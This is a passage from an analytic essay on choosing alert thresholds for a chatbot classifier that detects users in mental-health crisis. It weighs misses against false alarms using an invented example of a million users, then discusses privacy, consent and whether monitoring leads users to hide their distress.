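If a miss is *R* times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is the one that minimises

total cost = *R* × misses + false alarms.

As in the calculation for Cerebral, this means flagging anyone whose probability of being in trouble is above 1/(*R* + 1). The table applies this rule to the earlier invented example of a million users. That example has 280 cases with a psychiatric history and 420 without one, and the signals are weaker in the second group.

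| How many times as bad a miss is | Flag above | False alarms | Caught with a history (of 280) | Caught without a history (of 420) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8% | 1,300 | 138 (49%) | 65 (16%) |
| 100 | 1.0% | 9,200 | 207 (74%) | 151 (36%) |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 90,300 | 266 (95%) | 313 (75%) |

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the errors at the middle threshold are as bad as about 43,300 false alarms. The total rises to about 50,900 at the stricter threshold because it misses more people, and to about 102,300 at the looser one because it disturbs so many who are well. With Cerebral's ratio of 20, the best threshold misses 84% of the people without a history. So a company can miss most ordinary users in trouble even when its threshold correctly reflects how much worse it considers a miss than a false alarm.

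The ratio depends on what happens after a flag. If the chatbot only becomes a little more careful about agreeing, a false alarm does far less harm than a needless call to a relative, and the company can use a much lower threshold. But a mild response also prevents less harm, so less is lost when the classifier misses a case, and a low threshold is justified only if the response does some good. The company could use several thresholds, with a more careful tone at a low score and human review at a high one.

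### Privacy and trust

Users may also react to the monitoring itself. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* warns that people may stop using a chatbot that interrupts too often or seems intrusive. Others may keep using it but hide what they feel. Suppose a lower threshold raises a detector's sensitivity from 50% to 60% among suicidal users who write openly. If more than one in six of them then stops writing openly for fear of an alert, the detector will catch fewer people than before. Nobody seems to have measured how many would. The risk is probably greater for suicidal people than for Joan, who sees nothing in her messages to hide.

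To detect a change over weeks, a company has to keep some record of those weeks. Campos-Castillo points out that companion chatbots lack the legal confidentiality that protects conversations with a therapist. A company could delete the text and keep only a weekly score, which would be enough to show Joan's rise. But the score is a guess about her mental health, and *AI Psychosis* cautions that such guesses may count as sensitive health-related data and that advertisers could use them to target vulnerable people. The paper calls for companies to get consent and explain clearly what the system infers and how they use it. But if monitoring is optional, people who feel as well as Joan does will have little reason to turn it on.
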